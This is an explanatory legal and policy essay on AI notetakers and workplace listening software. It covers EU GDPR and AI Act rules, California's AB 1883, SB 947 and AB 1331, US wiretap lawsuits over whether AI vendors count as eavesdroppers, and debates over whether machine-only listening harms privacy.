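The Digital Omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, and *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

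The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person. This could help a vendor argue that transcripts labelled "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" fall outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the current definition. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv objects in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states are retreating from simplification.

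Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes EU plans to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The Commission's version would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, while letting people object. That would mostly help vendors that want to reuse conversations. An employer would still have to justify capturing them, and a guest on a call could object to the training only after learning which vendor had the recording.

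## The view that some uses should be banned even with consent

Consent, notice or a sound justification can each make listening lawful. Unions and some lawmakers argue that none of these should be enough for certain uses, mainly software that infers employees' emotions from their speech and software whose output alone can get them disciplined or fired.

The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a bill that is now law, includes an example from the bill's author, Isaac Bryan. Call centres for the insurers MetLife and Humana used software, now owned by Verint, that listened to staff to check that they sounded happy and receptive. It suggested corrections and reported to supervisors which workers had needed the most.

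One argument for a ban is that job applicants can't bargain over such software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) starts from the premise that privacy "should not be a commodity" that people trade for employment. Allowing consent can also hurt the people who refuse. If nine workers in a team of ten accept mood scoring, their manager may suspect the tenth of hiding something, so a rule that nobody can waive protects that person better than a right to refuse.

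Supporters also argue that the software doesn't work well. Unions say it may miss cultural differences in how people express themselves and label some ways of speaking as aggressive. Better software would weaken this argument but strengthen the one about privacy, because an accurate reading of someone's feelings is more intrusive than a bad guess.

### What AB 1883 prohibits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It has no exception for employees who consent. Illinois, by contrast, lets a company collect a voiceprint from anyone who signs a release.

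Under the bill, a surveillance tool is almost anything, other than a person watching, that collects employees' communications or behaviour, and the definition mentions audio. An AI notetaker therefore counts as one, but an employer breaks the law only by using it to assess emotions. Until late August, the bill covered any AI tool "capable of" assessing emotions. Under the final wording, a company can probably keep a notetaker with a sentiment feature if the feature stays off.

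Neural data means measurements of the nervous system, such as readings from a headset that tracks brain activity. It doesn't include what software infers from other information, so an estimate of stress based on someone's voice would have to be covered by the ban on inferring emotions instead.

The safety wording is ambiguous. Employers may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could exempt any safety tool, including one that listens for anger. Barnes & Thornburg instead reads it to mean that a tool for safety or any other purpose is lawful only if it falls outside the ban. The official digests support the firm's reading, since the July digest listed safety as an exemption and the August one dropped it. But legislators also deleted a clearer sentence that had denied the safety exception to tools that infer emotions,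 so a court could go either way.

A separate exemption covers developing aircraft for the national airspace and products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so a defence company couldn't rely on the exemption to score the moods of ordinary office staff.

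The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors may also sue. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. The law has no rule for counting violations. For a call centre that scored 200 agents, the maximum would be $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation. If each call counted as a violation and each agent took 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $4 million a day.

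### What legislators dropped

Many summaries of AB 1883 describe earlier drafts. GovBuddy's own summary, on the same page as the correct text, still includes gait analysis and a right for employees to sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) also reported the right to sue, three weeks after legislators had removed it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that they dropped:

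- the right of workers and their unions to sue;
- protection for independent contractors;
- the ban on inferring whether workers are engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising a union;
- the ban on inferring protected characteristics, such as religion or disability;
- the bans on drawing inferences from gait and on using facial recognition to discipline or fire people;
- the ban on using surveillance tools to break employment, safety or civil rights laws;
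- the Labor Commissioner's duty to enforce the law, which is now a power to do so.

Legislators broadened the law in April by removing the first version's definition of emotion recognition, which was the analysis of biometric data and physical state, including facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. However, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) still describes the ban as limited to biometric data.

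### Discipline on a machine's word

Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The term covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to help people make decisions or replace their judgment, so it clearly includes software that grades calls.

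If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it wrong or can't confirm it. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that a system played a part, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

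Human review may not catch many of the system's errors. *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a June draft that required an independent investigation, but the final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. Suppose the software hears "I can't refund that" as "I can refund that" and fails the employee for making a false promise. A reviewer who only rereads the transcript will confirm the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer would have to play the recording, if the employer has kept it.

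California's SB 947 also covers only discipline and dismissal. Cutting a worker's bonus because of a low score, which union representatives say can happen in British call centres, might not count as discipline under the law.

Some of what AB 1883 lost survives here. Employers may not use automated decision systems to infer protected characteristics or to break employment law. They also may not "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. The committee's June analysis had "or" instead of "and". The change matters if a permanent monitor's summaries suggest that a team is likely to unionise, because an employer might be able to make that prediction legally as long as it doesn't punish anyone.

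Under SB 947, a worker's consent doesn't make an automated dismissal lawful, although GovBuddy's summary suggests it does. A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement that does so explicitly, sets pay and conditions, and protects staff from algorithmic management. This fits the argument about bargaining power, because a union can refuse an employer more easily than one employee can. AB 1883 doesn't allow unions to waive its rules.

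Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. He shared the concern about automated decisions, but objected that the bill made businesses give notice about "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to its limits on customer ratings, which he considered a valuable way to reward good employees. SB 947 dropped both the advance notices and the limits on ratings. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill later also dropped workers' right to sue, coverage of independent contractors, and a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data.

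The third law, AB 1331, bars employers from monitoring staff in workplace bathrooms without a court order, whether or not the tool uses AI. Employees can leave surveillance devices outside, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. An employer may still require a badge or personal alarm if it doesn't detect or record sound or video and has no AI built in. A worker with an always-on headset can therefore usually take it off before entering the bathroom. The summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) mentions break rooms and off-duty hours, but the final law covers neither.

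### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors as well as employers, whereas AB 1883 applies only to employers. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which here includes voices, faces and typing patterns. Software may detect that an employee raised their voice but may not infer that the employee is angry, even if it labels the anger an "attitude". Pain and fatigue are physical states, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a sleepy driver.

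The guidelines also treat software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's hybrid video calls as prohibited, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. A call centre may analyse its customers' emotions, but only if it doesn't track its employees' emotions at the same time. Avoiding this is easiest when each side of the call has its own audio channel.

The exceptions are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and that the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. An employer can't reuse data it collected under an exception.

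The Forum identifies two uncertainties for AI notetakers. The Act doesn't clearly address software whose main purpose is transcription but which can also infer emotions. It is also unclear whether "biometric" has its GDPR meaning, which covers only data that can identify someone. If it does, software that measures tone but can't recognise the speaker might escape the ban. The Commission rejects that reading in its guidelines, but they don't bind the courts.

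AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, or informs decisions about promotion and dismissal, is generally lawful but "high-risk". Vendors must manage risks, document how their systems work and design them for human oversight. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the systems, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not postpone the emotion ban. It is separate from the proposed GDPR changes.

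The high-risk category may also apply to vendors that don't think of their product as monitoring. Under draft Commission guidance described by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the vendor of a general-purpose tool should exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts. A notetaker company that advertises "insights into team performance" could therefore be subject to the heavier duties.

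### Two scores from one call

Suppose a call-centre worker tells a customer, "As I said, there is nothing more I can do." One program classifies the worker as irritated from the pitch, pace and volume of their voice. Another does so from the transcript alone.

| Rule | Score from tone of voice | Score from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1883, from January 2027 | Unlawful | Unlawful if it describes the agent's feelings |
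| SB 947, from July 2027 | Can't be the sole basis for discipline or dismissal | The same |
| EU emotion ban, since February 2025 | Unlawful, except for medical or safety reasons | Outside the ban |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply to the excepted uses | Apply if the employer uses the score to evaluate staff |

California treats the two scores alike because AB 1883 covers any AI inference about emotions, whatever evidence it is based on. The transcript score would probably have been lawful under the first draft's definition. The Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text, although their example concerns the tone of an article. The program that reads the transcript uses only the words, as it would if the agent had typed them, though someone could argue that a transcript comes from a voice.

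The EU's distinction between voice and transcripts makes some sense if the worry is that emotions can't be read reliably from the body. An employee can dispute a transcript score by pointing to the words, but can hardly prove that they didn't sound irritated. Transcripts are also a poor guide to emotion, though, because they often lose sarcasm. If the objection is to employers probing their staff's feelings at all, California's rule is more consistent. In Europe, the GDPR still requires an employer to justify the transcript score.

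Vendors can try to avoid California's AB 1883 by changing what they measure. A program that checks whether agents apologise or follow a script doesn't infer emotions. A "warmth" score is harder to classify, because it could describe either the agent's service or their feelings. The EU guidelines say that the ban on inferring emotions also covers attitudes, but AB 1883 doesn't address whether attitudes count.

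### The case against a ban

Business groups prefer limits on how employers use the results. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that a blanket ban would prohibit legitimate tools, including ones that detect unsafe driving, study workers' gait to organise a warehouse, identify thieves or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Public employers feared that it would make violence and fraud harder to investigate. A coalition including the California State Association of Counties called the bill "too broad, too expensive, and too dangerous".

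Much of this criticism concerns drafts that never became law. Later versions dropped the ban on gait analysis and the right to sue that the County of Fresno had warned about. Employers can still use cameras, badges and messaging software if they don't use AI to infer emotions from the data. A program can also flag a slur in a customer call without inferring whether the agent was angry.

Employers will still have to find out which features their software includes and switch some of them off, and the state expects to spend about $2.5 million a year on enforcement. But turning off a sentiment score is little work compared with the impact assessments that European employers have to write.

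Safety is the best argument against a strict ban. A hospital might want software that detects when a visitor is becoming furious and alerts security before anyone hits a nurse. In the EU, this use could qualify for the exception if the hospital showed a real need. In California, the hospital could argue that it was using the tool on visitors, but the microphone would also pick up the nurses, and the safety wording might not protect the hospital. Legislators could fix this with a clear exception for threats to life and health that barred any other use of the data.

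Supporters of emotion software also promote it for hiring and training, and HR Dive cites a forecast that the market could reach $9 billion by 2030. HR Dive also reports a University of Michigan researcher's view that the technology's ability to measure emotions is still contested. Some employees might find the feedback useful anyway, and under AB 1883 they can use such software themselves, as long as their employer isn't using it on them.

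## Whether the AI vendor is a tool or an eavesdropper

In US lawsuits over AI listeners, judges often have to decide who was listening before they decide who had to agree. Someone who takes part in a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, because the others know that this person can hear them. If an AI notetaker is only a tool of the participant who switched it on, the main claim under California's wiretap statute, CIPA, fails. If the vendor itself is listening, it is an outsider and needs everyone's consent. Most US suits over AI listeners rely on CIPA, so this question decides many of them.

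The answer also matters to the vendor's customers, because section 631 of CIPA covers anyone who helps an outsider to eavesdrop. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over software that recorded people's visits to the Papa John's website. National Law Review reports that Papa John's was a party to those visits, and that the plaintiff hadn't alleged that it helped someone else to listen. In a March 2026 decision on PeaceHealth's website, a court held that people can't sue a company under the federal Wiretap Act for procuring someone else to intercept communications, according to Inside Class Actions. If other courts follow that decision, customers will face less legal risk under federal law.

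### A tape recorder and a second listener

California judges usually start from two older cases, which Judge Illston recounts in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (N.D. Cal. 2025). In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call with the plaintiff and later played the tape to others. A California appeal court rejected the section 631 claim because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), Joan Clark listened to a call on an extension telephone at the request of one of the speakers, and the Supreme Court of California let the other speaker sue her.

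An AI notetaker resembles both a tool and an eavesdropper. A participant switches it on and gets a record of the call, as the man in *Rogers* did with his tape recorder. But the vendor usually hears the words as people speak them, as Clark did.

### The extension test and the capability test

Federal judges have drawn two rival tests from these cases. The extension test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom, a weight-loss company, used software from FullStory that recorded visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling so that Noom could play them back. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, but nobody alleged that it used them itself. The court therefore compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* and treated FullStory as an extension of Noom. Under this test, a vendor is its customer's tool unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

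The capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which involved similar software. The court held that a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. One reason was that the *Ribas* court never considered what Clark intended to do with what she heard. The other was the wording of section 631. Its second clause prohibits learning the contents of a communication in transit, and its third prohibits using them. If a vendor became a third party only by using the contents, every vendor that violated the second clause would also have violated the third, making the third redundant.

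The argument from the wording is weaker than it looks, because the third clause would still add something when no participant invited the listener, such as when someone taps a phone line and then sells what they hear. The argument from *Ribas* is better. Clark listened because Ribas's ex-wife asked her to, and the ex-wife was the one who stood to gain. If helping a participant were enough to make a listener that participant's tool, Clark would have been one.

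Defenders of the extension test can reply that Clark was a person who could remember the call and testify about it, while software that returns a transcript and keeps nothing is more like a tape recorder. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the listener can do with the words, which is roughly what the capability test measures.

A judge who applied the capability test literally would treat almost any company that handles calls on its own servers as an eavesdropper, even an ordinary voicemail provider, because the company could misuse the calls. Vendors would also gain less from promising not to train on customers' calls, since they could be liable even if they kept the promise.

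Some judges take a third approach and treat any separate company as an outsider. Judge Illston considered this approach less helpful. Even fewer ordinary suppliers would count as tools under it.

### Google, ConverseNow and Invoca

Misael Ambriz phoned Verizon's customer service line, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. Google's software first spoke to him as a "virtual agent", then listened to his conversation with a human employee, transcribed it and suggested replies. Ambriz sued Google under section 631. In June 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in *Ambriz v. Google* without choosing between the two tests. She relied on section 631's exemption for phone companies and their agents when they act to operate their services. Ambriz's lawyer had conceded that Verizon was a phone company. Ambriz argued that the exemption covered only listening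 that was necessary to the service, but Lin found no such limit in the text.

Lin doubted that Ambriz could fix the claim but let him try. The amended suit also concerned calls to companies such as Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. Google argued that it had supplied a tool like a tape recorder, and that it could train its models on the calls only with its business customers' permission. In February 2025 the court adopted the capability test and let the case continue, as Goodwin explains. Google's alleged ability to use the calls to improve its models was enough. According to Top Class Actions (2025), the judge stressed that the court had to accept the complaint's allegations as true at that stage.

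In *Taylor*, Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order pizza, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. The voice came from ConverseNow, whose software handles calls for more than a thousand stores in 43 states. ConverseNow argued that because Domino's had routed the call to it, it was the other party and couldn't be an eavesdropper. Judge Illston disagreed because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. That seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the statute by answering in someone else's name.

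Illston adopted the capability test and found most of the evidence that ConverseNow met it in the company's own public statements. Its website described a "self-learning system" that improves by processing millions of conversations a month, and its privacy policy said that it used the information to improve its products and advertisements. Human agents sometimes listened in to finish complicated orders and help the system learn. Taylor didn't have to show that ConverseNow intended to use her call for itself, but she did have to allege that it meant to intercept the call. Illston inferred that intent because the company had tailored its software to Domino's phone system.

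Section 632 protects only confidential conversations, and ConverseNow also argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor had given her name, address and card number, which was enough at that stage.

The third ruling came from the federal court in San Diego in November 2025. Invoca's software turns its clients' calls into dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts, picks out particular phrases and detects callers' sentiment. Farley and Saladrigas report that the court rejected Invoca's claim to be an extension of the company the customer had called. The court adopted the capability test and found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that Invoca could use the calls for itself and did so.

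Taylor and the plaintiff suing Invoca both alleged actual use, so their claims would probably have survived the extension test too. Of these three rulings, only *Ambriz* clearly depended on the choice of test, because Google denied training on the calls without permission and argued that the complaint didn't allege such training.

A vendor can also win under the capability test. In a suit over Salesforce's chat software, which the healthcare company Kaiser used, a judge adopted the test in 2023 but found the complaint hadn't shown that Salesforce could do anything with the messages except pass them to Kaiser. The plaintiffs added details about how Salesforce trained its AI models on such messages, and in 2024 the same court let the claim continue. Farley and Saladrigas note that plaintiffs' lawyers now search vendors' websites for statements about training. For instance, the woman suing SoundHound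 over her call to Chipotle quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company uses conversations for its own purposes, according to Bleicher and Landis.

### The case against Otter

Justin Brewer's suit is one of four class actions filed against Otter in 2025. A judge combined them that October because their allegations were so similar (Mealey's, *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns*, 2025). The combined complaint alleges that Otter's bot captured screenshots as well as speech and voiceprints (ZwillGen). Otter argued that it only serves the host and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. Judge Eumi Lee told the lawyers at the hearing on 3 August 2026 that the injury argument was not persuasive (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026).

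Lee issued the order ten days later. The outcomes below come from accounts by O'Connell, Baird Holm and Mealey's in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA, on eavesdropping | Continues for every California plaintiff | Otter allegedly keeps and uses conversations for its own models |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues | The training may amount to a tortious purpose, which would cancel the account holder's consent |
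| Illinois biometric privacy law | Continues | The plaintiffs adequately alleged that Otter collected voiceprints |
| Federal and Californian laws on computer access | Dismissed | The plaintiffs had not alleged a loss of the kind these laws cover |
| Invasion of privacy | Continues for one plaintiff | That plaintiff described a call with a medical provider, while others described their calls only as "sensitive" |

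The plaintiffs may amend most of the claims that Lee dismissed. Losing the computer-access claims matters least, because those laws mainly target hacking. The privacy ruling may cause more trouble. Clifford Chance reports that Lee required plaintiffs to give some factual detail about a conversation before a court could treat it as confidential. Section 632 also uses the term "confidential", so a plaintiff who says nothing about the subject of a meeting may have difficulty there too. People may be reluctant to describe a private meeting in a public filing, but a general description seems to be enough, since the successful plaintiff only had to mention the medical provider. Taylor listed the types of details she had given.

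In the order, Lee decided only that the complaint made a plausible case against Otter, and no customer is a defendant. Some summaries overstate this. Clifford Chance wrote that the court had held Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper. O'Connell notes that the order is not a verdict, but told financial advisers that under it, consent laws also apply to Otter's customers.

Otter can still contest almost everything, including whether it trained on these particular calls and what the participants knew. It might also argue that its bot is a party to the meeting because it appears in the participant list. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by two people who had installed a browser extension and then accused its owner, Gen Digital, of intercepting their searches. The plaintiffs called the extension a "known party" to their browsing but hadn't shown that Gen Digital wasn't one, according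 to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025). That reasoning could help Otter against its own account holders, but it helps much less against Brewer, who installed nothing.

UC Today quotes Sam Liang, Otter's chief executive, as saying of the accusations, "If they accuse us, then they could accuse everyone else". People could probably bring similar claims against other notetaker companies that train on the conversations they capture, but a company that doesn't has a much better defence under the extension test.

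Lee's decision may influence the judge in the Granola case, which is before the same court. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, published before the order, predicted that how Lee classified Otter would directly affect Granola's exposure. Granola would have a harder time claiming to be a known participant because it has no visible bot.

### Three vendors for the same calls

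Suppose an insurance broker in Sacramento transcribes every client call without telling the clients. The broker is choosing between a vendor that trains its models on the calls, a vendor whose contract forbids this, and a company that sells software to run on the broker's own computers.

The first vendor is an outsider under both tests. Even if it strips out names before training, it has already heard the clients and still gets the benefit. It might argue that better models improve the service the broker pays for. Judge Jenkins accepted a similar argument in *Lisota*, though only under a federal exclusion for communication providers. But Illston treated improving ConverseNow's products as the company's own purpose. The argument would be stronger if the vendor trained a separate model for this broker alone, because nobody else would benefit.

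Many vendors let customers opt out of training. If the broker opted out, the vendor would again count as the broker's tool under the extension test, even though the clients' words would still go to the same servers and the clients wouldn't know about either arrangement.

The second vendor is clearly a tool under the extension test, as long as it keeps its promise. Under the capability test, the result depends on whether "able" means technically or legally able. A company with the audio on its servers can physically copy it into a training set, whatever its contract says. *Ambriz* suggests a contract won't end a case early, but Google's contracts let its business customers allow training without telling callers. A contract that ruled out training altogether would be better evidence that the vendor isn't able to train on the audio.

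Contracts with the broker also do little to reassure the clients, who can't enforce them and may not learn of a breach. The vendor could strengthen its position by deleting the audio once it has delivered the transcript, or by encrypting stored transcripts with a key that only the broker holds. It should also check its terms for rights it doesn't intend to use. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns that some courts treat a vendor as an eavesdropper because it keeps a right to use meeting data, even if it never exercises that right.

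The same questions apply to the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor sends audio to a transcription company and the text to a model provider, a client could argue that each is a separate listener. The vendor's promise not to train on the conversations offers little protection if a supplier can train on them.

The third company never receives the calls, so it is in much the same position as the manufacturer of the tape recorder in *Rogers*. It is a tool under both tests, unless its software sends back error reports or backups that contain what people said. This applies only if the processing happens on the broker's machines, so Granola's app, which sends the sound elsewhere for transcription, would not qualify.

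The broker could also record the calls and send the files to a vendor afterwards. Section 631's second clause covers only communications in transit. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a ruling for Prudential, the financial company, in which the court rejected a claim because the outsider gained access only after transit. Vendors that advertise instant transcripts give up this defence. ConverseNow's website promised to record orders "in real-time", which helped Taylor's claim.

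None of these choices makes it lawful for the broker to record secretly. Section 632 also applies to participants in a conversation, whoever built the recorder, so the broker could owe damages even if the software never connects to the internet. The third option mainly protects the software company.

Both tests also assume that the vendor's customer is taking part in the conversation. If two clients talk to each other beside a permanent monitor in the broker's waiting room, the broker isn't a participant, so the software can't be a participant's tool, even if the model runs locally.

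### What could settle the question

No appeals court has chosen between the two tests, partly because a company that loses a motion to dismiss normally can't appeal until the case ends, and many settle before then to avoid the risk of large damages. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal immediately. Losing plaintiffs brought the appeals over Papa John's and Gen Digital, but the Ninth Circuit resolved both in short memorandum decisions that don't bind other courts. In early 2026, Crowell's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* was still reporting conflicting trial rulings.

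The most relevant appeal so far is *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), over a chat feature on the shoe company's website. The Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling for Converse because the plaintiff had shown, at most, that the chat vendor could read her messages, not that it did so in transit. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* concludes that capability alone is not enough. That is right about proving that someone read the messages, but whether the vendor is an outsider is a separate question. A plaintiff could therefore pass the capability test at the start of a case and lose later for lack of evidence that anyone read the messages. The ruling would help notetaker vendors less than chat vendors, because notetaker software has to process the words to transcribe them.

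*The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law-school article, contrasts *Ambriz* with the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision in *Popa v. Microsoft*, which it presents as shifting the balance in the opposite direction. But *Popa* was about standing, so it could keep some plaintiffs out of federal court without deciding what CIPA means.

Since CIPA is a state law, the Supreme Court of California has final authority over its meaning, and the Ninth Circuit could ask it to choose a test. *Ribas* would support the capability test. The main argument for the extension test, which makes fewer vendors liable, is that CIPA is a criminal statute, and courts normally resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Judge Chhabria applied that principle in the 2025 case about tracking on a clinic's website, as Maatman, Donoho and colleagues (2025) explain in *California Federal Court Narrows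 CIPA In-Transit Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology*.

California's legislators could also settle the question, but SB 690 left it to the courts. An amendment narrower than that bill's first version could treat a vendor as its customer's tool if the vendor may not use the conversation for anything else, deletes it after delivering the transcript, and can't get the customer to waive these limits. The GDPR draws a similar line between processors and controllers. The amendment would give the broker's second vendor a reliable defence and the first vendor a reason to stop training on calls. Section 632 would still require the broker to tell the clients.

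## Whether listening by a machine counts when no person hears it

The lawsuits over vendors mostly rest on the assumption that software can eavesdrop. Some people disagree, arguing that you lose privacy only when another person learns something about you, so a machine that processes a conversation and shows it to nobody does no harm. Others think the capture itself is the harm, because the speakers no longer control who might hear their words later. This disagreement matters most for agents that listen continuously, since no person will listen to most of what they pick up.

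### Posner and his critics

In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, a *Washington Post* article, Richard Posner (2005), then a federal appeals judge, argued that collection and processing of data by machines "cannot, as such, invade privacy". He was defending the kind of programme that Americans were debating in December 2005, in which the National Security Agency monitored communications inside the United States without following the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. A computer is not sentient, so on this view the search harms nobody, and it even protects privacy by keeping most of the data away from intelligence officers. In a later article that Young (2006) quotes, Posner placed FISA's limits at the point where an officer wants to examine a conversation that the program has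 picked out.

City Journal's *Talking Sense on Spying* applied the same reasoning to keyword searches. It argued that a computer can't eavesdrop because it doesn't know what anyone is saying, and criticized FISA for treating such searches as surveillance.

Critics mostly accepted that computers aren't sentient but denied that this settles whether automated listening counts. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) replied that computers can't really do anything by themselves and that people decide what the software looks for. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* argued that companies and governments use the results of automated scanning even if no employee reads the messages. Google, for example, earned advertising revenue from scanning Gmail. Jay Stanley's *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)* (2012), written for the American Civil Liberties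 Union, proposed that eavesdropping matters to the extent that it can have consequences for the person overheard, whoever or whatever does the listening.

Stanley's test suits AI listeners better than Posner's does. The searches Posner described passed a few messages to an officer and did nothing with the rest. Co-op Legal Services' software scores every call, so an employee can get into trouble over a call that no manager has heard. A language model can also summarize a day of conversation on one page, so a manager can learn the substance of all of it without listening. Posner's reassurance depended on most conversations never reaching a person, but summaries make it easy for all of them to do so.

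Capture by a machine can't be harmful in itself. A hearing aid constantly processes the speech of people who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone minds, because the sound goes only to someone who is already there. Machine capture becomes a reasonable worry when the words, or conclusions drawn from them, could reach someone outside the conversation.

### Where the law draws the line

The 1968 Wiretap Act defined interception as "aural" acquisition through a device, which suggested that someone had to hear the words. Congress changed this to "aural or other" acquisition in 1986, so someone who uses software to collect a conversation can violate the Act without ever playing it back. The definition doesn't clearly settle whether the Act applies when the software discards the words before anyone could obtain them.

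The GDPR is less ambiguous because it covers any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", and lists collecting, storing and erasing data as examples. It applies more readily to machines than to people. For example, it generally doesn't cover a manager who overhears two employees and only remembers what they said, but it does cover software that analyses the same remarks, even if the software reports nothing to anyone.

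The European Court of Human Rights considered an argument much like Posner's in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of online communications by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government accepted that it had interfered with the applicants' right to private life, but argued that the only meaningful interference could have occurred when it selected communications for examination.

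The court instead described bulk interception as a "gradual process", in which the interference grows from one step to the next. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2021) lists four stages: interception and initial retention, filtering, examination, and continued retention and use. The right to private life applies at every stage. The court considered intercepting communications and immediately discarding them an interference, though not a particularly significant one. It allowed states to run such programmes for national security, but found the UK's safeguards inadequate.

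Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had taken a similar position in a 2018 case about number plates. It held that automatic plate checks by police interfere with the rights of every driver scanned, even when the system finds no match and deletes the data at once.

The Strasbourg judgment sets particularly strict rules for selectors, the search terms that determine which communications an analyst may examine. An independent body must approve at least the categories of selectors in advance. If a selector is linked to an identifiable person, the agency must justify using it and record why. The judgment is about intelligence agencies, but the distinction between general and personal search terms also makes sense in an office. A monitor that listens for the word "fire" intrudes much less than one that listens for a particular employee's name, even if both pick up the same sound.

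### Who can sue over a machine

In US federal courts, the same disagreement has resurfaced in disputes over standing. A plaintiff must have a concrete injury to sue, so a judge may have to decide whether a machine's listening injures anyone.

Ashley Popa visited a pet-supplies website that used Microsoft's Clarity, software that records visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing for the website's owner to replay. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap statute, which, like the federal one, covers acquiring a communication's contents through a device. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that she had no standing because she had identified nothing embarrassing or private that Clarity collected. Judge Jed Rakoff, who wrote the opinion, compared the software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. Popa argued that a breach of a privacy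 statute was injury enough, but Rakoff replied that the common law had never recognised a "free-roaming privacy right", only specific wrongs such as intrusion upon seclusion. He left open whether such tracking could be offensive if it involved, for example, medical or financial information.

Goldman criticizes the comparison with a clerk in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, pointing out that a clerk is unlikely to record shoppers' conversations with other people. MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms* reports that Popa's lawyers tried again, arguing that the law protects people from prying eyes whether or not their affairs are sensitive, but the court confirmed its ruling.

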